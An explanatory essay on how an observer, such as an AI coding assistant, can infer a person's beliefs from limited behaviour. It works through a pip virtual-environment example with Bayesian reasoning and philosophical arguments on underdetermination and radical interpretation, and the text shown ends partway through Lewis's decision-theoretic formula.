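# Inferring a human collaborator's beliefs from limited behaviour

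## What does it mean to infer a person's beliefs from their behaviour?

Inferring a person's beliefs from their behaviour means working out what they take to be true from what they do and say. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. Someone who sees a neighbour patting his pockets at his front door, for example, concludes that the neighbour thinks he has lost his keys. This is part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and perceptions to others and to use those attributions. Philosophers have asked what makes such an attribution correct, and decision theorists have asked how much a choice reveals about the chooser. Computer scientists now build assistants that have to infer the beliefs of the people they work for, usually from very little evidence.

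An ordinary software fault shows the difficulty. A programmer runs a program written in Python, and it stops with a ModuleNotFoundError, which means Python cannot find a piece of code the program tries to load. She asks an AI assistant to reinstall the package that contains the missing code. The machine already has the package, but in a different virtual environment, which Python's *Virtual Environments and Packages* describes as a self-contained directory with its own version of Python and its own packages. People keep several environments on one machine because two programs may need conflicting versions of the same package. Her program runs in an environment that lacks the package, while pip, the installer, works in the one that has it. If the assistant does exactly as she asks, the program will fail again with the same message, because installing a package that is already there normally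 has no effect, according to the Python installation guide.

The case comes from *BASIS* (2026), a study of requests that rest on mistaken beliefs. Ruan, Wang and colleagues judged about 47% of the instructions in a set of real coding sessions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. This particular confusion is common. In *Why you should use `python -m pip`*, a Python developer reports having lost count of the people who needed help because pip was installing for a different copy of Python from the one they had in mind. In *Module not found but it's already installed*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a user could not load the data-analysis package pandas although pip reported it as present. One command revealed that pip belonged to Python 3.9 while the program ran on 3.11.

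Several quite different beliefs could have led the programmer to type her request.

She may think that the package isn't installed on the machine. If so, she is missing a simple fact, and the assistant can tell her that the package is installed in another environment and that the program will run if she starts it from there.

She may think that the package is on the machine but damaged, perhaps because a download stopped halfway. Telling her that the machine has the package wouldn't help, because she already believes that. She needs to see that the files are intact, which the assistant can show by loading the package in the environment that contains it.

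She may think her copy is too old to contain the module she needs. In that case she wants an upgrade, even though she called it a reinstallation. Users disagree about whether reinstalling should include upgrading. When pip's developers asked users what its forced-reinstall option should do, 88 thought it should keep the same version and 82 thought it should fetch the newest.

Or she may know that there are two environments and want a copy of the package in the one she is using now, believing that the assistant will put it there. The assistant should then install the package using the same Python that runs her program. Moving the program to the other environment was a good answer for the programmer who thought the package was missing, but it would undo a separation that this programmer may have set up on purpose.

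### From the world to an action, and back

A belief is something a person takes to be true, even when she isn't thinking about it. *Belief*, an encyclopedia entry by Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), describes the role that is supposed to unite all beliefs, which is that believing something typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. Beliefs also vary in strength. The programmer may be certain that the package is missing or merely suspect it, and where that difference matters, a probability from 0 to 1 can represent how strongly she believes it. Philosophers dispute whether believing something is just giving it a high probability, but either way the belief helps to explain what she does.

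A belief only partly explains an action, because a person must also want something in order to act. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. If she didn't want a beer, the same belief wouldn't send her there. Decision theorites represent how much a person wants an outcome with a number called a utility. Utility doesn't measure pleasure. As Rescorla (2024) points out in *Bayesianism*, someone can prefer an outcome because it is fair or honourable and be less happy for it. The programmer presumably gives a high utility to a working program. She may also care about leaving her other projects alone, which the assistant cannot infer from the error message.

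An observer who claims that a programmer believes a package is missing from her machine is making a belief attribution. The attribution and the belief can be right or wrong independently. For example, the observer may be right that she thinks the package is missing even though it is installed.

An attribution predicts what she will do only when the observer adds what she wants, what she has noticed, and how she turns these into a plan. A belief model is a full account of this kind. In one, she read only the last line of the error, took it to mean that the package was absent, wants the program running before lunch, and chose the quickest repair she knows. In another, she read the whole message, suspects a damaged file, and wants a clean setup to hand to a colleague. The candidate set contains every belief model under consideration that fits her behaviour so far. After her one request, it has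 at least four members, one for each belief described above, and many more if her wants and habits also vary.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, describe the causal chain that a belief model has to fill in. The world produces perceptions, perceptions combine with existing beliefs to produce new ones, and beliefs and desires together produce actions. This chain might explain the programmer's request. The package is in one environment and her program runs in another. She sees an error that names a module but doesn't indicate that a second environment matters. Past errors have taught her that this message means a package is missing, so she concludes that it is and, because she wants the program to run, asks for it to be reinstalled. She would have made a different request if she had known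 that the package was in another environment. *UserHarness* (2026), a framework for modelling the users of AI assistants, builds on the same principle that people act on their beliefs and change them only in response to evidence they can access.

An observer can usually see some of what a person perceived and some of what she did, but not the belief that connects them. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to infer that belief. The first is to reason forward from what the person could have perceived to what she probably concluded. An assistant that can read the error message she saw can infer that someone who saw only that message would probably think the package was missing. The second is to reason backward from her action. She wrote "reinstall", a word people tend to use for something they once had, so she may believe the package was installed before. The two methods can suggest different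 beliefs, as they do slightly here, and a careful observer combines them.

Reasoning backward from actions to beliefs requires an assumption about how beliefs and wants turn into actions, which reasoning forward from perception can partly do without. If the programmer picked her repairs by rolling dice, her request would carry no information about what she believed. Milch and Koller (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, make the usual choice and assume that the agent acts rationally, which is called a rationality assumption. This lets them use decision theory to calculate how likely each action would be, where earlier systems relied on a human expert's guess. They also use an agent's actions to infer facts about the world that the agent has observed and the observer has not. If the assistant didn't know that a second environment existed and then saw the programmer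 type a command to switch to it, it could infer that there probably was one.

### What the observer has to go on

The evidence is whatever the observer can see the person do. For an assistant, that means the commands she runs, the wording of her requests, her edits to files, her hesitations, and anything she said earlier in the conversation. Even small actions can be strong evidence. If she has just added the package to the project's list of requirements, she probably thinks it was never there. If she deletes the package's folder before asking for help, she more likely suspects it is damaged. If she starts typing a command to activate another environment and then erases it, she has at least thought about environments. A remark from the previous afternoon that she was setting up a fresh environment for this project would make it much more plausible that she wants a copy of the package there.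 Ruan and colleagues use similar evidence: what the user observed, what the user asked for, and up to ten earlier turns of conversation.

Such data are limited in content as well as length. They record what she did in her actual situation, but not what she would have done if the error message had included the name of the environment. They also include only what the assistant can observe, which may be her terminal but not the web page where she read the advice to try reinstalling. Her direct answers to questions count as behaviour too, since her beliefs and wants produce her words as well as her commands, though an answer will often reveal more than a command.

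Most of these clues favour one belief model over another without proving it, so the observer needs a way to weigh them. The standard one is Bayes' rule, which works with three probabilities. The prior is the probability the observer gives to a belief model before seeing the behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of that behaviour if the belief model is true. The posterior is the probability of the belief model once the behaviour is in. The rule connects them in one line:

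P(model | behaviour) = P(behaviour | model) × P(model) / P(behaviour)

The bar means "given". The posterior is the likelihood times the prior, divided by how probable the behaviour was overall. Dividing makes the posteriors of all the candidates add up to 1. Rescorla explains that evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis when the evidence would be surprising in general but expected if the hypothesis is true.

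Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 that the programmer thinks the package is missing, 0.1 that she thinks it is damaged, 0.1 that she thinks it is out of date, and 0.2 that she knowingly wants a second copy. She then writes "reinstall". Most people who think a package is missing would write "install", so the likelihood of "reinstall" might be 0.2 for them. It might be 0.8 for people who suspect damage, 0.1 for people who want a newer version, because most would write "upgrade", and 0.3 for people who want a second copy. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood and rescaling gives about 0.44 for missing, 0.30 for damaged, 0.04 for out of date and 0.22 for the second copy. The word "reinstall" has roughly tripled the probability that she suspects damage. A missing package is still the most likely explanation, but its probability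 is now below one half.

Choosing the priors and likelihoods is harder than doing the arithmetic. General knowledge about users gives only rough guidance on the priors. When the developers of pip asked people with two to ten years of Python experience to explain the tool, over 90% showed no deep understanding of it, but only four people held factually incorrect views. That gives a weak reason to expect that the programmer has overlooked something, and less reason to expect that she holds a detailed but false theory of how pip works. The likelihoods depend on the rationality assumption and on guesses about how people phrase things. The calculation also assigns all the probability to the four listed accounts, so their posteriors add up to 1 even if none of them is true. None would be true if, for example, she were following a colleague's checklist and had no view about the package.

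### Predicting, attributing and helping

An observer might infer a person's beliefs to predict what she will do next, to state correctly what she believes, or to help her. These purposes are easy to confuse because in simple cases an inference that serves one also serves the others, but this isn't true in the package example.

An assistant can predict what a person will do without inferring what she believes. After the assistant runs the installation and reports that it has finished, the programmer will almost certainly run her program again. All four accounts give that prediction, so an assistant that gets it right has learned nothing about which belief she holds. It could even make the prediction without any notion of belief, from a tally of what programmers usually do after an installation. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that a predictor can be as accurate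 as possible without explicitly describing the other person's mental state, for instance by using something that always varies with what the person is really considering. They call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt one's own actions well to others functional theory of mind, and they hold that strength in one does not imply strength in the other. Their definition of literal theory of mind covers predicting beliefs as well as actions, but the programmer example is a reason to separate the two.

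An assistant can also infer a person's belief correctly and still fail to help her. Suppose it recognises that a user wrongly thinks a package is missing, then reinstalls the package because someone with that belief would want it to. Her program would still be broken. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, warn against confusing a correct attribution of a belief with an endorsement of the ineffective action the belief leads to. One of their cases concerns a timetable for five meetings that is the best possible for a person who has not heard that a certain slot is unavailable, but unworkable for a colleague who has. An observer could correctly predict that the uninformed person will propose this timetable, but would be wrong to recommend it. It may be sensible to tell her about the slot first.

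Ruan and colleagues caution that solving a user's problem does not show that an assistant has grasped the user's belief. The assistant might get rid of the error by starting the program from the other environment, with no opinion about what the programmer believes. If she thought the package was damaged and nobody told her otherwise, she may conclude that the reinstallation fixed it and ask for another one the next time the message appears. If she instead wanted a second copy in her current environment, starting the program from the other one would not have helped her.

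How much of a false belief a helper ought to correct is a separate question. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a household robot that keeps quiet about a person's mistaken belief until it gets in the way of what the person is doing. In one example, David is wrong about where the apple is, and the robot fetches it from the refrigerator only once his error has kept him from finding it. That rule seems reasonable there. It would also keep a helper from correcting the programmer about the exact version of her package if her program runs on any version. The rule is less obviously right for her false belief about the environments, which may do no harm today but may well delay her by an hour next week.

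## Why do many belief models fit the same finite behaviour?

The programmer's request to reinstall a package fitted at least four accounts of what she believed. Watching her for longer would rule some of them out, but others would still fit, and an observer could always construct new ones. Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Kyle Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces the idea with a shopping bill. If someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, she can't have bought six oranges, but she could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

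Kyle Stanford distinguishes two kinds of underdetermination. In holist underdetermination, a prediction fails and the evidence doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it was wrong. In contrastive underdetermination, the evidence supports a hypothesis but also supports a rival. Someone observing a collaborator faces the holist problem when she does something surprising, and faces the contrastive problem even if everything she does is expected.

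### When a prediction fails

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the holist problem in the early twentieth century. He argued that a hypothesis in physics predicts nothing by itself. A physicist has to combine it with other theories, assumptions about the instruments and a description of the set-up, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is false. His example was Foucault's measurement of the speed of light in air and in water. If light was a stream of particles, it should have travelled faster in water, but it travelled more slowly. Duhem argued that a determined physicist could still have kept the particle theory by changing her assumptions about how water acts on the particles.

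Astronomers faced this choice when Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated with Newton's laws. They kept the laws and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly wrong, and in 1859 Leverrier proposed another new planet, Vulcan, to explain it, but nobody ever found it. Tulodziecki (2025) recounts in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* that this time the fault lay with Newton's theory, which Einstein's replaced. Astronomers could not have known from the failed predictions alone that adding a planet was the right repair for Uranus but the wrong one for Mercury.

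Belief attributions fail in the same way. Suppose the assistant decides that the programmer's only mistake is to think the package is missing. It tells her that the package is in another environment, gives her the command that starts her program there, and expects her to run it. Instead she asks for a reinstallation again. The assistant's prediction rested on a belief (B: her only mistake was to think the package was missing), a want (W: she just wants the program to run), a perception (P: she read the message) and some planning (R: she acts on what she reads). The failure has this logical form, where A is the action the assistant expected:

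If B and W and P and R, then A.
Not A.
So not B, or not W, or not P, or not R.

We can't deduce more than that. She may think the package is damaged, so its location doesn't matter. She may want a separate copy in her current environment. The message may have scrolled off the screen before she read it, or she may have read it, meant to switch, and repeated her earlier request out of habit. Any of these would explain what she did, but they call for different replies.

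Duhem confined his argument to physics, but Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended it to everything people believe, including mathematics and logic. He gives the everyday example of the claim that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Someone who walked down the street and saw none would normally give the claim up, but he could keep it by deciding that he was hallucinating. Quine concluded that a person can hold any statement true "come what may" if he changes enough of his other beliefs. An observer who thinks the programmer doesn't know the package is there could protect that attribution in the same way. If she says she knows, the observer could decide that she is joking, and if she opens the package's folder, that she is looking for something else.

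People seldom go that far. Quine thought this was because they prefer simple revisions that disturb their other beliefs as little as possible. An assistant with the same preference would first suppose that the programmer missed its message, since it could then keep its account of what she believes and wants. This is a reasonable first guess, but the fact that a revision is easy to make is not evidence that it is correct. If she wants a separate copy, an assistant that attributes every surprise to her inattention will keep giving her the same useless advice.

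Quine's argument also applies to the programmer's own beliefs. If the reinstallation finishes and her program still fails, she might conclude that the package was faulty to begin with, that pip is broken, or that the assistant never ran the command. So an observer who knew everything she believed this morning, and had seen everything she has seen since, would still need to know how she revises her beliefs to work out what she believes now.

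### When every prediction succeeds

A record with no surprises in it is underdetermined too. The standard illustration comes from drawing curves through points. If a curve f passes through points at x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, then so does

g(x) = f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at every one of those points. Between and beyond them, g can be as far from f as one likes. A new point leaves at most one value of c standing, but anyone can then add another factor to the product and start again.

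Nelson Goodman made the same point about ordinary generalisations in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if someone first examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Let the date be next New Year's Day. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two generalisations disagree about the first emerald a miner digs up in January. (No emerald has to change colour for this to work.)

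Saul Kripke's example, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), is closer to belief attribution because it concerns the rule a person is following. He defined an operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers have all been correct for both plus and quus, a function that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 + 57, she should answer "125" if she has meant plus and "5" if she has meant quus. Words for ordinary objects have the same problem. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of "tabair", which applies to any chair at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any table elsewhere.

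The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that Kripke's sceptic grants that the person remembers her past perfectly and asks whether any fact about it makes it true that she meant plus. This is a deeper question than how to find out what she meant. One might reply that she would have said "125" if someone had asked. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that they have no dispositions for numbers too long to think about. Verheggen describes the questions he raised as still unresolved. For an observer, the reply also has a simpler problem, because a record of what she did doesn't include what she would have done.

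Goodman and Kripke showed by example that rival rules can fit the same finite record. Showing that a particular rival deserves attention takes a further argument, and nobody seriously expects a colleague to use quus. But a collaborator's past actions can easily fit rivals that do deserve attention.

Suppose the assistant has watched the programmer meet a ModuleNotFoundError eight times in two months. Each time, she asked for the package named in the message, the assistant installed it, and her program ran. The machine had only one environment throughout. She may believe the error means that the package is nowhere on the machine or, correctly, that the Python running her program can't find it. With a single environment, both beliefs lead to the same request. Or she may have no view of what the error means and be following a colleague's advice to install whatever the message names.

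When two belief models give the record the same probability, their likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule:

P(model 1 | record) / P(model 2 | record) = P(model 1) / P(model 2)

The first eight errors leave the observer's relative confidence in the two models unchanged, and eighty errors of this kind would too. Then a colleague sets up a second environment, and a ninth error appears there. If the programmer thinks the error means "not on this machine", she will probably ask for an installation. If she thinks it concerns the Python that is running, she will more likely check which environment is active. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she asks for an installation with probability 0.9 under the "not on this machine" model and 0.3 under the other. A single request then triples the odds that she holds the mistaken "not on this machine" belief.

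### What further evidence could settle

Kyle Stanford distinguishes transient underdetermination, which lasts only until new evidence arrives, from the permanent kind, which no possible evidence would remove. The kind of new evidence needed also matters to someone observing a collaborator.

Sometimes more behaviour of the same kind is enough to tell two explanations apart. The programmer's word "reinstall" suggested that she suspected a damaged package, but she may simply use that word for every installation. Her next few ordinary requests would show which. Suppose that a person with this habit writes "reinstall" for 90% of the packages she has never had, and a person without it for 10%. Each time the programmer writes "reinstall" for a package she has never had, the odds that she has the habit are multiplied by nine, so three such requests multiply them by 729. Even an observer who started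 out thinking the habit fifty times less likely than its absence would now think it almost fifteen times more likely.

The eight errors were different, because only a new kind of data could separate the beliefs that fitted them. Laudan (1990) gives an astronomical example in *Demystifying Underdetermination*. Ptolemy put the earth at the centre of the planets' motions and Copernicus put the sun there. If astronomers record only the direction in which each planet appears, any observation that supports Copernicus also supports Ptolemy. Another thousand nights of such records wouldn't decide between them, but other kinds of evidence do. With the programmer, a second environment would provide that evidence, as would asking her directly what she thinks the error means.

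There may also be belief models that no behaviour could distinguish. In physics, Newton's laws predict the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Two belief models would be equivalent in this way if they predicted the same behaviour from the programmer in every possible situation, including her answers to any question. In a contrived example, one model has her believing the package is missing, while the other has her knowing where it is but acting and speaking for the rest of her life as if she didn't. A pair like this can be constructed for any belief attributed to anyone, just as Descartes' all-powerful deceiver can be invoked against any belief about the world, so it gives no special reason to doubt this attribution. A more troubling pair would differ about both her beliefs and her wants, with the differences cancelling out in every choice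 she could make. Whether such pairs exist is a question for decision theory, and Quine, in his later work on translation, doubted that there is always a fact about which model is right.

It can be hard to tell which of these situations one is in. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin pointed out that what people can observe changes as instruments improve, so theories that look inseparable today may be told apart later. An assistant that could see how far the programmer scrolled through an error message would have evidence about what she saw that her commands don't provide. But Tulodziecki notes that a stubborn defender can keep a temporary tie going indefinitely by adjusting another assumption after each new result.

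### Fit, support and simplicity

Those adjustments have drawbacks, and Laudan thinks that philosophers who draw dramatic conclusions from underdetermination have ignored them. He accepts that indefinitely many theories entail any finite body of evidence. But a theory can be logically compatible with evidence, or even entail it, without explaining it or gaining any support from it. Compatibility is especially easy to achieve, because one can always drop the assumption that linked the theory to the awkward result. The theory then loses whatever else that assumption helped it to predict. For example, if an observer defends a belief attribution by supposing that the programmer types at random, no later command can contradict the attribution, but the observer can no longer use it to predict what she will type next.

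Laudan also distinguishes the nonuniqueness thesis, that every theory has at least one equally well supported rival, from the egalitarian thesis, that all its rivals are equally well supported. Goodman's argument supports only the weaker nonuniqueness thesis, since a record of green emeralds still counts against "all emeralds are red". Evidence can also sometimes decide between the theories actually in dispute. In the eighteenth century the Paris academy of sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to measure the shape of the earth. Newton's theory, unlike Descartes', implied a bulge at the equator. The scientists who collected the measurements found the bulge, even though they mostly favoured the Cartesian side.

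Laudan's argument against the egalitarian thesis is convincing. The programmer's eight requests make it unlikely that she thinks the error is harmless. But Laudan leaves nonuniqueness open, and that alone can mislead an assistant if the programmer's requests support two beliefs well and the right response to one is wrong for the other.

Laudan adds that Bayesians don't have to treat theories with the same confirming instances as equals, because different priors lead to different posteriors. After the eight errors, an assistant that prefers one of the two beliefs does so only because of its prior assumptions about programmers in general. Those assumptions may be good ones. Laudan and Leplin argue that a hypothesis can gain support from facts it doesn't predict. Atomic theory, for example, gained support from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, by way of statistical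 mechanics. Similarly, a survey of other Python users is indirect evidence about this one, though it will mislead the assistant if she is unusual.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry further replies on Quine's behalf that the principles of good reasoning Laudan relies on are also beliefs that a person can revise. An observer's assumptions about people should be open to revision too. "People usually mean what they say" and "people choose sensible means to their ends" rule out many candidate belief models, but either assumption could be false of the person being observed.

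Other philosophers worry about rival theories only once they have seen them. Philip Kitcher wrote, "Give us a rival explanation," and then we can judge whether it is serious. This is a fair demand in science, where the convincing examples of rivals come from a few highly mathematical parts of physics. Tulodziecki observes that the recipes that guarantee every theory a rival produce hypotheses such as "the world obeys this theory only while someone is watching", which threaten all knowledge equally. The demand is much easier to meet for belief attributions, because a belief model has a belief, a want, a perception and a style of planning to adjust, and real people differ in all of them. A physicist may need years to build a serious alternative to a successful theory, but the programmer's one request easily yielded four accounts of her beliefs.

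The obvious way to rule out quus and grue is to appeal to simplicity. In Verheggen's volume, James Shaw argues that a person meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the sums she and others have done. Simplicity is harder to use as a general tie-breaker, because what looks simple depends partly on the words one starts with. Someone raised on "grue" might find "green" the contrived one. Goodman's solution was to trust words entrenched through past use. Philosophers also appeal to other theoretical virtues, such as scope or coherence with other theories, though Bas van Fraassen holds that these are reasons to use a theory, not to believe it. Tulodziecki sees a more practical difficulty. Scientists take rival theories seriously because all of them have such virtues, so the virtues often fail to decide between them. The two beliefs that fit the eight errors are an example,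 since each takes a single sentence to state.

Unlike emeralds, presumably, people also follow rules with odd exceptions. Some software teams will release a new version on any day from Monday to Thursday but not on Friday, because a failure would ruin the weekend. An observer who watched such a team from Monday to Thursday and chose the simplest rule would wrongly expect a release on Friday. Preferring simple belief models is still a sensible way to set priors, but it isn't enough on its own, and a theorem establishes this for agents who may reason badly.

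### Beliefs nobody listed

The hypotheses compared so far are ones that someone has thought of. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), Kyle Stanford argues that the real problem is the hypotheses nobody has thought of. These pose a problem even if future evidence could distinguish them from current theories, as long as they fit the evidence available now and scientists face this situation repeatedly. He thinks the history of science shows that scientists do. As physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes', then to Newton's and today's, the evidence at each stage also supported later theories that nobody had yet imagined. He infers that today's theories probably have unimagined rivals too, but concedes that history is fallible evidence for this. In *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, Sample reports critics' reply that particular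 circumstances explain why earlier scientists missed the later theories, which would weaken the inference to the present. Sample thinks the problem can help clarify what scientists are obliged to do as inquirers.

A version of this problem, called misspecification, occurs when a system infers beliefs from a fixed list of hypotheses that doesn't include the true one. Suppose the programmer is working through a colleague's checklist, which starts with reinstalling the package, clearing pip's stored downloads and restarting the terminal. The assistant considers only whether she thinks the package is missing or thinks it is damaged, and it starts with even odds. Each of her next five actions has a probability of 0.1 if she thinks the package is missing, 0.3 if she thinks it is damaged, and 0.95 if she is following the checklist. The odds of "damaged" over "missing" triple with each action and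 reach 243 to 1, so the assistant becomes more than 99% sure that she suspects damage. But the five actions together are more than 300 times as probable if she is following the checklist as they are if she thinks the package is damaged.

The assistant can't detect this from its posteriors, but there is a clue in the likelihoods. Under the "damaged" model, those five actions had a combined probability of about 0.002. But any particular long sequence of actions is improbable if the person has many options at each step, so the assistant would need to know how improbable such sequences usually are when the model is right. Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't solve the problem either. The assistant would have to estimate how likely the programmer's actions are if she believes something else, and it can't do that without some idea of what else she might believe. The physicists in Kyle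 Stanford's history got past this problem because somebody eventually thought of a new theory, but an assistant with a fixed list can't add one, however long it watches her.

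## When two attributions fit equally well, is only one correct?

A colleague picks up an umbrella on her way out, although the sky is clear. Perhaps she thinks it will rain later and wants to stay dry, or perhaps she thinks it will stay sunny and wants shade. Either combination of belief and desire would give her a good reason to take it, and nothing else she has done this morning favours one over the other. Most people would say that one of the two attributions is correct and the observer doesn't know which. Some philosophers think that in certain ties there is no fact about which attribution is correct.

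When two belief attributions fit a collaborator's behaviour equally well, one may be correct without the observer being able to tell which, or there may be no fact about which is correct. Shakespeare either had an even number of hairs on his head the day he finished *Hamlet* or he didn't, though nobody knows which. But Hamlet has no particular blood type, because Shakespeare never gave him one, so no research could reveal it and even a hedged guess like "probably type O" would be a mistake.

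### Quine's rabbit

Quine argued that translators are in the second position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thought experiment, which he called radical translation. A linguist meets speakers of a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that it means "Lo, a rabbit". She has already worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no, so she can test her guess. She points at another rabbit, asks "Gavagai?", and hears "Evet". When she points at an owl and asks again, she hears "York".

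A second linguist thinks the word refers to an undetached part of a rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is an undetached part of one, so every answer that supports the first translation supports this one too. To test the two translations, a linguist could point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to show that the word refers to the whole animal. Quine replied that the linguist must also translate the expression she takes to mean "is the same as". If it means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits the second translation too. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed stronger versions of the test, while Christopher Hookway argued that a rival translation could always fit the answers.

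Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that rival theories in physics can also fit all the evidence, and nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that adopting a theory of the physical world settles the facts about tables and trees but not the translation. Two linguists who agree on every physical fact could still attribute different theories of the world, and therefore different beliefs, to the same speaker. Quine held that the physical facts fix all the facts, so he thought the linguists had no further fact to disagree about.

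Robert Kirk objected that this argument works only if no facts besides the speaker's responses bear on translation, and that anyone who grants this has already accepted the conclusion. That seems right, and the later disputes are also about which facts count as evidence for an attribution, since that determines whether two attributions really fit equally well.

Quine would count as evidence what the colleague does and would do, including which sentences she would agree to. If she would answer yes to "Will it rain today?", that favours the rain pair. The two pairs would still fit equally well only if some odd but consistent translation of her words made her answer fit the shade pair too. Quine would then say there was no fact about which belief she had. He would still expect her friends to take "rain" to mean rain, because conversation goes more smoothly that way.

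### Davidson's principle of charity

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, changed the linguist's task from translating sentences to saying under what conditions they are true. He called this radical interpretation. The interpreter can tell which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. For example, she might notice that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, which sentences a speaker holds true depends both on what the sentences mean and on what the speaker believes. The interpreter knows neither and needs one to work out the other.

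Davidson's solution, which he called the principle of charity, was to make two kinds of assumption about the speaker's beliefs. The first, coherence, is that her beliefs are largely consistent and that she reasons logically. The second, correspondence, is that she believes what the interpreter would believe in her position, especially about things they can both see. A speaker who says "Es regnet" in a downpour therefore probably believes that it is raining, and her words probably mean that. The interpreter revises these first guesses after hearing more. Davidson based the principle on the view that a creature without largely coherent beliefs would have no beliefs to interpret, not on kindness.

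We can use correspondence to attribute to the colleague the belief that the sky is clear now, but that belief is compatible with both pairs. Coherence means the attribution should also fit the rest of her behaviour. If she hung her washing outside before she left, she probably doesn't expect rain. She might also have both reasons, expecting sun at noon and rain by five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes Davidson's view that when someone has several reasons for an action but acts on one of them, that reason caused the action. So there could be a fact about why she took the umbrella even if she had both beliefs and both wants.

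Davidson accepted that two interpretations can sometimes fit equally well. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter could decide that she means green by "blue" and has a true belief about emeralds, or that she means blue and has a false one. Davidson held that nothing in the world makes one of these right, and that the interpreter can choose either as long as they stick to it. He compared the two interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Unlike Quine, he didn't conclude that there are no facts about meaning.

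Rawling thinks this comparison fails. Feet and metres measure the same objects, and a simple rule converts one into the other. No such rule converts one interpretation into another, and the beliefs themselves differ between interpretations. A movement that is a signal on one interpretation may be a mere scratch on another, with fewer beliefs behind it or none. Only the person's dispositions to behave stay the same. Beliefs then look like devices for keeping track of behaviour, which is a problem for Davidson, who needs them to cause actions. The umbrella example supports Rawling's objection, because "it will rain" and "it will stay sunny" can't be two ways of measuring one belief when at least one of them will have turned out false by evening.

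### Agreement or intelligible error

The main objection to charity is that it makes real mistakes hard to attribute. The observer sees a clear sky and expects it to stay clear. If he interprets his colleague so that she agrees with him as much as possible, he will decide that she expects sun and wants shade. But she may have read yesterday's forecast by accident and wrongly expect rain. An assistant that interpreted the programmer this way would assume she knew the package was installed, because the assistant knows it, and would miss the mistake it most needed to find. Charity would also hide real disagreements, because the interpreter would decide that anyone who said something he thought false was using words in an unusual way.

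The usual reply is that an interpreter should prefer the attribution that makes the speaker's errors understandable, even if another would have the two of them agree more. Davidson sometimes wrote of maximising agreement, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this misleading. It says an interpreter should attribute a belief she thinks is false whenever what she knows about the speaker makes that more reasonable.

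Lewis (1974) made this more exact in *Radical Interpretation*. He proposed that a single method of learning from evidence should lead to roughly our beliefs when applied to our evidence, and to roughly the other person's beliefs when applied to theirs. This replaced the crude rule that other people believe what we believe. Most people who had read a forecast of rain would expect rain, so if the colleague read one, the observer should attribute that belief to her, even if he knows the forecast was a day old.

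This reply works well for mistakes that come from bad evidence, but mistakes in reasoning are harder for it to handle. Lewis acknowledged that people's training affects how they learn, and that some never learn to beware of hasty generalisation. He therefore advised against applying the principle too strictly. An interpreter who takes this advice must still decide how strange a person's reasoning can seem before a mistaken interpretation becomes the more likely explanation.

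### Lewis and the physical facts

Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the state of every particle in his body and how he would react in other circumstances. The problem is to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?" rather than how we could find them out. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs. So if all the physical facts left a question about Karl's beliefs open, that question would have no answer.

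Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, reconstructs Lewis's solution from papers and letters that span decades. It has two kinds of principle. Principles of fit connect beliefs and wants to their usual causes and effects. In Lewis's simplified version, a probability function P represents what a person believes and a function U gives the utility of each way the world might be. P and U fit her only if, whatever evidence e she received, she would go on to choose the act with the highest value of

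value of act a after evidence e = sum over worlds w of P(w | a, e) × U(w)

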